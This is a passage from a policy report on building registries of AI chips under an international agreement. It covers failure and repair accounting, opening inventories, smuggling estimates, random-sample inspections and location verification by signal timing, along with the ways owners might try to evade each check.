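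A resale should be reported in the same way as the first sale, but the seller may be harder to compel. Convergence Analysis notes that the United States already requires American organisations to report some transfers, such as those of military technology, but has no precedent for requiring reports of sales between two foreign organisations. The United States could threaten to cut off firms that refuse, but Convergence Analysis expects allies to object. An international agreement would avoid much of this problem, because each government would require its own companies to report.

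The designs barely cover repairs, although repairs could cause more chip movements than sales. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites monthly hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent in IBM's AI systems, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If a site held 100,000 chips in 12,500 eight-chip servers, and the IBM rate applied to whole servers, 250 to 625 servers would fail each month. If all of them went to the vendor, 2,000 to 5,000 chips, most of them in working order, would leave the site each month and return later.

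Requiring fourteen days' notice each time a data centre sends a chip for repair would leave expensive machines idle. The authority could instead approve a standing route between the data centre and a registered repairer, and the repairer would report each arrival and departure. If the repairer returned a different chip, it would have to record the new chip's number against the server and account for the old chip.

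Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body has certified its destruction. The owner may not destroy it without supervision, and nobody may salvage or resell its components without permission. These rules are strict because an owner can easily claim falsely that a chip is broken, and a chip with one faulty part may still be useful. Shavit would instead have owners report damage, and would investigate only when someone lost a large number of chips or destroyed them beyond recognition.

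### How many chips fail

The number of disposals depends on how often chips fail, and nobody seems to have published a good figure. CNAS estimated about 5 per cent a year for Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI chip that preceded the H100. It had no field data for the A100, so it adjusted Nvidia's specification using failure rates from Titan, an older American supercomputer. The specification gave a mean time between failures of 108 years, which means that 0.92 per cent of chips fail each year. Titan's processors had failed about once in three years, although the manufacturer's figure was 16 years. This suggested that chips in real use fail about five times as often as specified, which for the A100 would be roughly 5 per cent a year.

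The multiplier comes from a single machine with much older processors. CNAS also gives an optimistic figure of 0.67 per cent, based on the best number Nvidia reported. Out of 100,000 chips, 670 to 5,000 could therefore fail each year.

Newer studies count failures that interrupt work, which need not destroy a chip and can happen to the same chip twice. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a best figure of 56.6 hours between failures for a cluster of 3,000 processors. That works out at 155 failures a year, or 5.2 for every 100 chips, which is close to the CNAS estimate but does not confirm it. The paper also reports that Meta had to restart one training run on 992 A100s more than 105 times in about two months. At that rate there would be over 60 restarts a year for every 100 chips, which is certainly more than the number of chips Meta scrapped.

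*Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analyses two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer with Nvidia A40, A100 and H100 chips. It estimates that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent extra capacity to cope with failures. A site that needs 100,000 working chips might therefore keep another 5,000 to 20,000 as spares, and a registry must list these too, even if they are not installed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that AI chips need racks, cooling and networking to work, so an owner can show that spares are idle simply by stacking them on a table.

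None of these studies reports how many chips owners throw away. Five per cent is a cautious figure for planning, and data from a working registry would soon allow a better one.

### A chip balance for 100,000 chips

A chip balance applies the material balance equation from nuclear safeguards to chips, with scrapped chips among the removals. Here is one year at an invented site, on the assumption that 5 per cent of the chips fail and the owner scraps all of them:

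| Item | Chips |
|---|---:|
| Opening inventory | 100,000 |
| Received (5,000 replacements and 2,000 additional chips) | +7,000 |
| Shipped to another owner | −2,000 |
| Scrapped | −5,000 |
| Book inventory | 100,000 |
| Physical count | 99,960 |
| Unaccounted for | 40 |

The 40-chip difference is only 0.04 per cent of the total, but 40 H100s are two and a half times the threshold in the draft treaty. A tolerance of 0.1 per cent would let 100 chips disappear from this site every year. Since chips are separate objects, the authority can require the balance to be zero. It can also compare the two lists of serial numbers to identify the missing 40. They might be five eight-chip servers that were sent for repair without a form.

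The lists matter even when the totals agree, because an owner could replace 500 H100s with 500 older chips without changing the count. The authority should also keep a balance in H100-equivalents. If an owner replaces 5,000 failed H100s with chips that are three times as fast, the number of chips stays the same but the site's capacity rises by 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The entry for scrap is the easiest to falsify. A sale normally has a buyer whose records can contradict the seller's, but when an owner reports destroying a chip, no second party expects to receive it. If the owner of this site reports scrapping 5,000 chips but destroys only 4,500 and moves the other 500 to a warehouse, the registry's totals still add up. If those 500 chips are H100s running at half their peak speed, they can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 47 days.

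The authority could not tell from the site's scrap rate whether 4,500 or 5,000 chips had genuinely failed, because estimates of the failure rate run from 0.67 to 5 per cent. If it knew that the true rate was exactly 5 per cent, and chips failed independently, chance would move the yearly total by only about 70 either way, and an extra 500 would stand out. Until much better data exist, somebody has to watch the destruction or examine the remains. At the CNAS rate of 5 per cent, the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would produce about a million failed chips to check each year.

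An agreement could even give owners a reason to exaggerate chip failures. The draft treaty allows its executive council to cap production of new chips at a level that covers replacements for ageing chips and modest growth. Under such a cap, an owner could falsely report that a chip had failed, keep it, and claim a new one.

### Servers, tenants and unregistered chips

A registry has to define what counts as one chip. Nvidia's recent chips join two dies in one package, the packages sit on boards, and a rack may hold 72 packages. Export papers may list only the rack. The simplest solution is probably to register the package as the chip and record which board, server and rack contain it. An owner who sells a rack could then file one report that updates 72 entries. If a technician swaps one chip, only the entries for that chip and its replacement need to change.

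Companies often hold chips that they don't own. A bank or leasing company may own chips that sit in another firm's building, while a third company uses them. CNAS's 2023 scheme makes the owner responsible for arranging inspections with whoever has physical access. This works if the owner is solvent, honest and in the same country. It would be safer if the authority could also give orders directly to the company that holds the chips, which would require the registry entry to name both the owner and the holder.

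Cloud customers may rent chips for only an hour. If the chip registry recorded every rental, the many changes of user would soon make changes of location hard to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a separate chip-use registry, in which data-centre operators record the kind and size of each job, the model and the project. An operator could probably falsify such brief records, or divide one large job into several small ones. Long leases are harder to classify. A company that rents 50,000 chips for three years controls them much as an owner would, so the chip registry should probably name it.

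A registry that begins with sales would miss chips that a company designs for its own data centres. According to Convergence Analysis, most of Nvidia's and AMD's competitors keep such chips and sell access to them through the cloud. Registering chips at the factory would catch these. It would also work against what Sastry and colleagues call "ghost chips", which are made secretly in an unregistered factory, because such a factory is hard to build. It would still miss chips made openly in a country that stays outside the agreement.

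When an unregistered chip turns up, the authority needs a way to register it late. It could record where the chip was found, who held it and whatever purchase papers exist, and mark the earlier history as unknown. Heavy penalties for late registration would deter smugglers, but would also discourage firms that had bought second-hand chips in good faith from reporting them. The authority would face this trade-off most often at the start, because nearly all the chips now in use left the factory before any registry could record them.

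## Counting the chips that already exist

A registry that starts today needs an opening inventory, which is the first full count of the chips already in the country. The registry calculates every later balance by adding to that count or subtracting from it, so an error in the count carries forward.

Suppose a country has a million chips but lists only 950,000 in its opening inventory. Over the next year, the registered owners receive 400,000 chips and scrap 40,000, so the books show 1,310,000. Staff then count the chips at every registered site and find exactly 1,310,000. The two figures match because both leave out the same 50,000 chips, and they could still match ten years later.

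An inventory can also list too many chips. If it had listed 1,050,000, the first physical count would have found 50,000 fewer. But if the count came late, the owners could first report the 50,000 nonexistent chips as scrapped and, under a cap on production, claim real ones as replacements. The first physical count should therefore follow soon after the declaration. To find chips that nobody has listed, the authority also needs an estimate that doesn't depend on the owners' lists.

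### From the factory down and from the data centre up

Such an estimate can start with production. A plant that processed 10,000 wafers with 60 dies on each made 600,000 dies, enough for 480,000 chips if 80 per cent of them worked, or 510,000 if 85 per cent did. Records from packaging plants and memory makers give two more upper limits, and the number of finished chips cannot exceed the lowest of the three.

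Outside researchers rarely see these records, so they estimate the number of chips from sales. Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from data-centre computing hardware in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales estimates. That would be 3.4 million chips at an average price of $30,000, or 4.1 million at $25,000. Epoch instead divides each quarter's revenue among the different chip models, but most of the 90 per cent ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* still span a factor of about two. The count doesn't subtract scrapped chips and leaves out some smaller makers.

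The other way to count chips starts with the buildings that house them. A state can order operators to declare their chips, then compare the declarations with building permits and grid connections. Epoch AI has shown that an outsider without this power can still learn a lot. According to its *Methodology* for data centres, its researchers usually hear of a site from news or company announcements, then buy satellite images and look for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. In the United States, an operator normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit often gives their number and size.

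The researchers estimate how much power the computers use from the size and number of the cooling units, then estimate the number of chips from the power. For example, a site might supply 100 megawatts (MW) to its computers and use 1,000-watt chips. Epoch multiplies chip power by about 1.74 to allow for the other electronics, which gives roughly 57,000 chips. Its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so the real number could easily be 41,000 or 80,000. That is accurate enough to show that an unlisted building is large enough to matter, but not to expose an owner who declared 50,000 chips and had 57,000.

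To estimate how many chips the registry is missing, the authority takes the gap between the two counts and subtracts chips that are scrapped, unsold or on their way to a data centre. For a single country, it must also add imports and subtract exports.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Nobody has proved that those chips went to China, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did.

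The gap is much less reliable for the whole world, because it is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. If the factory count is 20 million and the data centre count is 19 million, the gap is one million, and a 5 per cent error in the factory count could double it or remove it. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a real error of this size. Until April 2026, the researchers had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips properly from those of unnamed "Other" owners, which added about a million H100-equivalents to that category and to the world total.

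### What researchers know so far

Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch's count have been traced to an owning company. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners, counted as a group, and 3.36 million belong to other owners, some known and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, though that figure is a rough guess.

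They describe these totals as chips, but the unit is probably H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI uses for its totals. In its *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, 147,645 of Nvidia's older A100 chips count as only 46,554 H100-equivalents, while one recent Google chip counts as about 2.3. An authority therefore could not compare the 20.2 million total directly with a list of serial numbers.

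The 15.7 million "traced" chips are chips with a probable buyer, and most of the evidence comes from financial accounts. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership explains that the researchers divide that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, which they check against the companies' capital spending. They count the chips that Google and Amazon design as belonging to those two companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't attempt to show which country the chips are in.

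Knowing a chip's probable owner is still useful to a government, because it can order that owner to list its chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All five are American, so the United States could collect most of the world's opening inventory from them, although some of the chips would be in other countries.

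Researchers have located far fewer chips than they have assigned to owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had found the facilities housing 15 per cent of the total, but that figure is now out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of global AI computing capacity. By 3 December, Epoch AI put the share at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent.

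The other 54 per cent is missing from the database partly because the researchers concentrate on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, not because it is hidden. Most of the sites they list are in the United States, where local governments often publish permits online. Many other countries publish less. A state could probably use its legal powers to find much of the rest within its own borders, but a rival looking from outside would have a harder task than Epoch has in Texas.

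### Finding sites that nobody declared

If an owner declares nothing, the authority has to find the building by other means. Satellites are the most widely usable because they do not require the observed country's consent. Aircraft need access to its airspace, and getting electricity records usually requires help from its power companies.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for finding unconcealed sites by satellite at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to about 10 MW of power. A facility of that size needs a large cooling plant but may occupy only 2,000 square metres, which is an unusual combination. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A data centre a tenth of that size uses cooling equipment much like that of a hospital or hotel, so it attracts no attention.

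The evidence for the 10 MW limit is weak. It comes mainly from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. The classifier recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses prove little, since a classifier that recognised half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a more determined search might find smaller sites.

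Finding a data centre somewhere in a country is also harder than recognising one in an image. Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Its researchers then searched images of Madison County, noticed a large cleared area, and matched its buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Without the newspaper report, they would have had little reason to look at that county. They warn that they miss obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant share of the world's capacity. In practice, public research may therefore miss sites ten times as large as the 10 MW limit suggests.

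Electricity records can narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which was probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit that many. The same research includes an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as the smallest of these.

Whether satellite searches with a 10 MW detection limit are good enough depends on how much training compute the agreement allows. A site with 10,000 H100s running at half speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about two and a third days, but would need more than six years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Satellite searches would therefore be a useful safeguard under a 10²⁷ FLOP limit, but under a 10²⁴ FLOP limit a site too small to find could break the ban within a week.

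Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments may refuse to include sensitive military data centres in the inventory. A satellite could show such a building clearly without revealing how many chips were inside. Barnett adds that states expecting an agreement might stockpile chips beforehand, so an accurate count could be hardest to get in the months before the opening inventory.

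### Smuggled chips

Chips smuggled past American export controls are especially likely to be missing from ownership records. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 reached China in 2024, with a possible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled small purchases from resellers and larger orders placed by cloud companies acting as fronts. For each unknown, such as the number of fronts or the size of an order, it set a range of plausible values, based on known cases where possible. A computer then drew values from these ranges many times to estimate the total.

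CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Epoch AI produced a newer estimate in April 2026, covering everything smuggled to China up to the end of 2025. It approached the total from two sides:

| Side | Evidence | Main assumption | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
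|---|---|---|---:|
| Diversion | Indictments and press reports covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents that left legal channels | Between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling has come to light, most likely about 25 | 530,000 (180,000–1.6 million) |
| Resale | Press reports about dealers in China | 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each usually selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year | 700,000 (230,000–2.3 million) |
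| Combined | Both | More weight on diversion | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The combined figure is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's. Epoch's estimate for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure.

The similarity is weaker support than it seems, because Epoch took much of its resale model from CNAS and some of the same cases appear on both sides of its calculation. The result also depends heavily on Epoch's estimate of the share of smuggling that has been detected, which it based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true share were 10 per cent instead of 80, the same known cases would imply eight times as much smuggling.

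Customs records provide a check that avoids this assumption. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it covers only one route, and customs totals cannot show which chips were in the servers.

China could probably count these chips more easily than anyone else. Epoch notes that selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal within China, so their owners have less reason to hide them from Chinese officials than from American ones. But China might be reluctant to share the list, because the serial numbers would help the United States identify the suppliers.

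### Narrowing the gap

A declaration period without penalties would get some of the missing chips registered. The authority could set a deadline and promise not to punish anyone who registers chips before it, however they acquired them. For smuggled chips, the United States would have to join in the promise, because the smugglers broke its law. The promise should cover only chips made before the announcement, since traders who expected an amnesty would otherwise have a reason to buy more. Owners who had lost their paperwork or feared a fine would probably come forward, but an owner who planned a forbidden training run would not.

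Rewards for informants could begin as soon as the registration period ended. CNAS proposes such rewards for reports of export violations, modelled on an American securities-law programme that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty. CNAS thinks some of the 2024 smuggling cases could have brought penalties of $200 million, in which case an employee who reported one would have received $20 million to $60 million. An owner who knew that any technician could soon earn that much by reporting unregistered chips would have a strong reason to register them in time.

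With chipmakers' sales records, the authority could list the undeclared chips instead of only estimating how many there are. If a company gave it the serial number and first buyer of every chip shipped, the authority could cross off the chips that owners had declared and ask the first buyers where the rest went. The first buyer is often a server builder or distributor, and the trail may end at a foreign reseller that has closed. Barnett expects smuggled chips to be hard to trace for this reason. Even so, the authority would recognise a missing chip by its serial number if it turned up in a repair shop.

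Unregistered chips also become a smaller share of the total as more chips are sold. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's stock grew at the same rate from 20 million H100-equivalents, one million unregistered H100-equivalents would fall from 5 per cent of the total to 0.8 per cent in two years. CNAS (2026) cautions that chip production now limits AI computing growth and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build, so growth may slow. Under an agreement that capped production, the unregistered share would hardly fall.

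A falling share is also only partly reassuring, because the missing chips would still work. Barnett points out that enough of them could carry out an unmonitored training run, whatever their share of the total. A million H100s at half speed could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 23 days. If 5 per cent of them failed each year, about 600,000 would still be running after a decade.

Growth in the stock of chips strengthens the case for starting the registry early. When the stock grows 2.5 times a year, chips sold in the latest year make up 60 per cent of it, and those sold in the latest two years 84 per cent. A government that began recording new chips at the point of sale two years before an agreement took effect would need to search for only about a sixth of its chips.

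## Checking the registry by sampling, inspection and location evidence

A registry goes out of date as owners move, sell and scrap chips, and some owners will file false reports. The authority therefore has to keep checking its entries against the actual chips. It could not afford to examine millions of chips every year, but it can learn a lot from a small random sample if owners cannot predict which chips it will pick.

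### How many chips to check

CNAS worked out the size of such a sample for its proposed registry of exported chips. Suppose the registry lists S chips and N of them are missing from their registered places. An inspector who picks one chip at random has a chance of 1 − N/S of picking one that is in place. If she picks n chips, the chance that all of them are in place, so that she notices nothing, is (1 − N/S)ⁿ. To have a probability p of finding at least one missing chip, she needs

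(1 − N/S)ⁿ = 1 − p

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing gives the number of checks:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

In CNAS's example, smugglers have taken 10,000 of 1 million exported chips. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the smuggling, an inspector needs ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or about 229, checks. CNAS wanted the same confidence for every six-month period, so it doubled the figure to about 460 checks a year. If the chips stayed missing all year, the chance that both six-month samples would miss them is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

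The sample can be this small because the number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that are missing, and is roughly 2.3 divided by that share at 90 per cent confidence. The table applies this formula to CNAS's registry and to Epoch AI's world total of 20.2 million, treated here as a number of physical chips. It also shows how long the missing chips would take to reach two possible training limits if they were H100s running at half speed.

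| Missing chips | Checks in a registry of 1 million | Checks in a registry of 20.2 million | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 2,301 | 46,500 | 23 days | 64 years |
| 10,000 | 229 | 4,650 | 2.3 days | 6.4 years |
| 100,000 | 22 | 464 | 5.6 hours | 7.7 months |

If an agreement limited training runs to 10²⁷ FLOP, 464 checks every six months would give inspectors a good chance of noticing a theft of 100,000 chips before the thieves finished a forbidden run. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, even 1,000 stolen chips could finish a forbidden run between two samples. Sampling could still expose the theft afterwards, which might deter thieves.

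The 90 per cent figure is the chance of detecting a loss of that size if it has happened. The chance that a registry is sound after a clean sample is a different figure, because it also depends on how likely theft was before the check.

Honest mistakes complicate the result too. If one entry in 200 is wrong because somebody forgot to file a form, a sample of 229 will contain about one such error on average. The authority would have to investigate each missing chip to tell a clerical mistake from smuggling.

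### What the checks would cost

CNAS estimated that its programme would cost about $11 million a year. To save on travel, owners would post the selected chips to one of 30 overseas US Commercial Service offices, which would check and return them within a day or two.

Salaries make up most of the budget. CNAS assumed three staff at a central office and one at each of the 30 branches, at $300,000 each including overheads, which comes to $9.9 million. Scanners and cameras add $120,000 a year, and a stock of 100 replacement chips adds $800,000. Each inspection costs another $200 for postage and handling. The total is $10.92 million for 500 inspections a year and $11.82 million for 5,000, so the average cost per inspection falls from about $21,800 to about $2,400.

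By the same arithmetic, checking a registry of 20.2 million chips twice a year for 10,000 missing ones would take 9,300 inspections and cost about $12.7 million. CNAS says its offices could handle 30,000 inspections a year for $10 million to $12 million, but at $200 per inspection the total would be nearly $17 million.

The estimate is rough. Three months before CNAS published it, *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) put the cost of 5,000 inspections a year at less than $5 million, and Fist is also an author of the CNAS paper. But even CNAS's higher figure for 5,000 inspections is less than the price of 300 chips, at the $40,000 per chip that CNAS assumes.

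Inspections would also burden owners, because a technician has to take each selected chip out of a server. CNAS considered this burden minor because it expected inspections to affect one chip in 2,000 each year, while hardware failures would already force owners to replace between 13 and 100 of every 2,000. A newer figure, from the Delta supercomputer, is about nine replacements per 2,000 chips. At that rate, inspections would increase replacements by about a ninth, which is still tolerable. The burden would be greater where several chips share a board, since the owner might have to send the whole board.

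### What a random sample misses

A sample drawn from the registry cannot reveal unregistered chips, however many of the listed chips an inspector checks. During a site visit, she can partly correct for this by also choosing chips from the racks and looking up their numbers in the registry. She would then find unregistered chips in that building, but not in an undeclared one.

CNAS's formula treats all chips as equally risky, but CNAS also suggests checking the chips of trusted cloud companies less often. Suppose trusted companies hold 900,000 of a million chips and less familiar owners hold 100,000. A 90 per cent chance of noticing 10,000 missing chips takes 206 checks if they are all missing from the trusted group, and 22 if they are all missing from the other. Together that is 228 checks, almost exactly the number needed for the whole registry. The authority can therefore save money only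 by accepting a lower chance of catching trusted companies that cheat. That may be sensible for export controls, but it would be risky under an international agreement, because a government that wanted to cheat would probably use its largest and most reputable data centres.

Inspectors also lose confidence if they reduce travel by checking many chips at a few sites. Suppose a registry lists 100 data centres with 10,000 chips each, but one of the sites is empty. A random sample of 229 chips from the whole registry would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one listed at the empty site. Inspectors who visited five sites at random would have a 5 per cent chance of finding it, even if they counted every chip at all five.

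The most direct way for owners to defeat a sample is to appear to produce a missing chip when the inspector asks for it. They can bring back the real one or put its number on another chip. If this works half the time, only half of the missing chips are still detectable, and the inspector in CNAS's example needs 459 checks instead of 229. If it works nine times in ten, she needs 2,301, and if it always works, no sample is large enough. The method of inspection therefore matters at least as much as the number of chips checked.

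### Ways to inspect a chip

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compared checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They were writing about export controls, but expect that the same methods could help to monitor an international agreement. Depending on the method, government officials, exporters or accredited private auditors could do the work, although no accreditation system exists yet. These are their ratings for the methods that test where a chip is:

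| Method | Readiness | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspection | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during set-up |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
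| Location verification by response delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |

Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. "High" means that even a well-resourced group with links to a state would find the method hard to evade. That rating seems generous for return requests and response delay, for reasons given below.

Before an on-site inspection, the company submits its inventory, a map of its racks, its shipping records and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors then compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the official records. Avellar and Grunewald note that without a list of the chips that should be there, inspectors could not confirm that the right ones were present. At most, they might notice that a building was too small for the number of chips its owner had bought. This supports the claim that registries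 are a precondition, at least for physical inspection.

US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that chip smugglers had deceived audits by displaying non-working replica servers. Inspectors should therefore test whether a machine works, in addition to reading its label. An inspector could choose a server after she arrives, ask staff to switch it on, and require each chip to prove its identity by attestation, which means signing a fresh random message with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside the chip. A replica with a copied label cannot produce this signature without the key. Avellar and Grunewald also advise inspectors to check that the staff who meet them are the people named in advance.

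On-site inspections need trained people and travel, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them mainly for high-risk cases. For remote video inspection, a data centre installs permanent cameras, each within view of at least one other, so that another camera records anyone who tampers with one. Each camera holds a digital certificate that shows which device produced the footage. The main danger is that an owner could replace the live feed with AI-generated video. Laser scanners that monitor the same space would make this harder, because the owner would have to fake their readings at the same time.

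In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building while the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code the auditor has just invented. This requires no permanent cameras and makes it harder to substitute recorded or generated video, but staff could still give a live tour of the wrong building. The auditor should at least ask to see the outside and compare it with satellite images.

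Random return requests work like CNAS's postal inspections. The authority selects serial numbers, and the owners have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby office through an established courier. A chip smuggled to another continent is unlikely to arrive in time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of smuggling, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

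The method is much weaker for chips that stay within one country. If an owner has moved 10,000 registered chips to a secret hall three hundred kilometres away, an employee can drive a selected chip to the inspection office the same day. The chip is genuine and arrives on time, so the check does not reveal the move. To confirm which building a chip is in, a national authority has to inspect it there, without giving the owner enough warning to bring it back.

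### Timing a chip's reply

A chip could also help to prove its own location. GPS may be unreliable for this. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) points out that researchers have faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. The real signals also may not reach chips inside a data centre. IAPS instead recommends measuring how quickly the chip answers a message.

A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so if a message takes T milliseconds in each direction, the chip can be no more than 200 × T kilometres away.

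IAPS gives the example of a chip in Tokyo that replies to a landmark in Osaka. The typical one-way time between data centres in the two cities is 4.665 milliseconds, so the chip must be within 4.665 × 200 = 933 kilometres of Osaka, which makes it implausible that the chip is in China. If the owner had resold it to a company in Shanghai, the one-way time would be about 24.24 milliseconds and the limit 4,848 kilometres. Tokyo and Shanghai are both within that distance of Osaka, so the authority could not tell which city the chip was in and would have to investigate. A quick reply proves that a chip is nearby, but congestion or an indirect route can make a nearby chip's reply slow.

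With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this test to rented chips and rejects any claimed location outside the overlap. IAPS puts the precision of such methods at 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the calculation and the spread of landmarks. That is often enough to identify the country but not the building. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a landmark very close to the chip could locate it far more precisely. A landmark in the same data centre, with a one-way time of 0.01 milliseconds, would place the chip within two kilometres.

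To get that precision, the authority has to know how long the chip takes to prepare its answer. If signing takes one millisecond and the authority doesn't subtract it, the limit grows by 100 kilometres. If the authority subtracts a millisecond and the owner finds a way to sign faster, the chip could be up to 100 kilometres further away than it appears.

### How an owner could cheat the timing

The test shows where the secret key is, so an owner who extracted the key could keep it in Tokyo to answer messages and move the chip elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access and specialised laboratory tools might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by tiny differences that arise in manufacturing. Before sale, the manufacturer would run a program on the chip with many different starting numbers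 and record the results. An inspector could later send one of those numbers and compare the chip's answer with the recorded result.

Tee and Happel tested the idea on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, with two starting numbers and ten runs for each. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs identified it every time. They have not shown that the method works for large numbers of chips, or that a chip's fingerprint stays the same as the chip ages or changes temperature. If the 1.2 per cent error rate held across a registry of a million chips, single runs would misidentify 12,000 of them, more than the 10,000 missing chips that CNAS wants to detect.

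The program is also slow for this purpose, taking about 2.9 seconds per run. An owner who made it 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip 2,900 kilometres further away without changing the total response time. For now, fingerprints may therefore be more useful to an inspector who already has the chip in front of her.

An owner who cannot copy the key can still interfere with the timing. Adding a delay enlarges the area where the chip could be, so that it includes both the registered place and the real one. IAPS proposes a fixed time limit and an investigation of any chip that replies too slowly. Owners can also speed up messages by leasing dark fibre, spare optical cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the ordinary internet. This could mislead an authority that subtracts typical internet delays to get a more precise estimate. The 200-kilometre rule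 still holds, because light travels no faster in a private cable.

A radio or laser link through air or space could break the rule, since signals there travel at up to 300,000 kilometres a second. An authority could use that speed in its calculation instead, but it could then establish only that the chip in Tokyo was within 1,400 kilometres of Osaka, which no longer excludes China. IAPS found in its trials that this stricter rule might leave more than half of correctly located chips uncleared.

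The landmarks are vulnerable too. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of them shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 kilometres. A state with a landmark on its own territory would have the best opportunity to tamper with it.

Chips that are in transit, in storage or disconnected from the network cannot respond. A registry shows which chips should have responded, so the authority can identify those that did not. Suppose that 980,000 of a million registered chips respond from roughly the right place and 20,000 do not respond. If 10,000 chips are missing, all of them among those 20,000, four random inspections in that group have a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one. The authority could therefore use timing to check most of the registry and send inspectors to the owners of chips that do not respond. It would still need to inspect some of the responding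 chips at random, in case an owner has copied their keys.

### Deployment and objections in late 2026

Nvidia has built much of what this would need, but as a service for its customers. In December 2025, it announced optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor the health of their chips. The service, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The service supports the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. However, it offers attestation only on the newer chips, so an authority could not use it to confirm the identity of an H100.

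Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary form of location verification has been tested on H100s and that Nvidia is developing a version for Blackwell chips. In September 2026 they still classed the method as novel, meaning no enforcement system used it yet. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location verification on exported chips.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald expect the software to cost less than $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. IAPS had earlier thought a few dozen landmarks would be enough and the whole system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a network of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year. It adds that using existing cloud servers, as the H100 demonstration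 did with Google's, might be cheaper.

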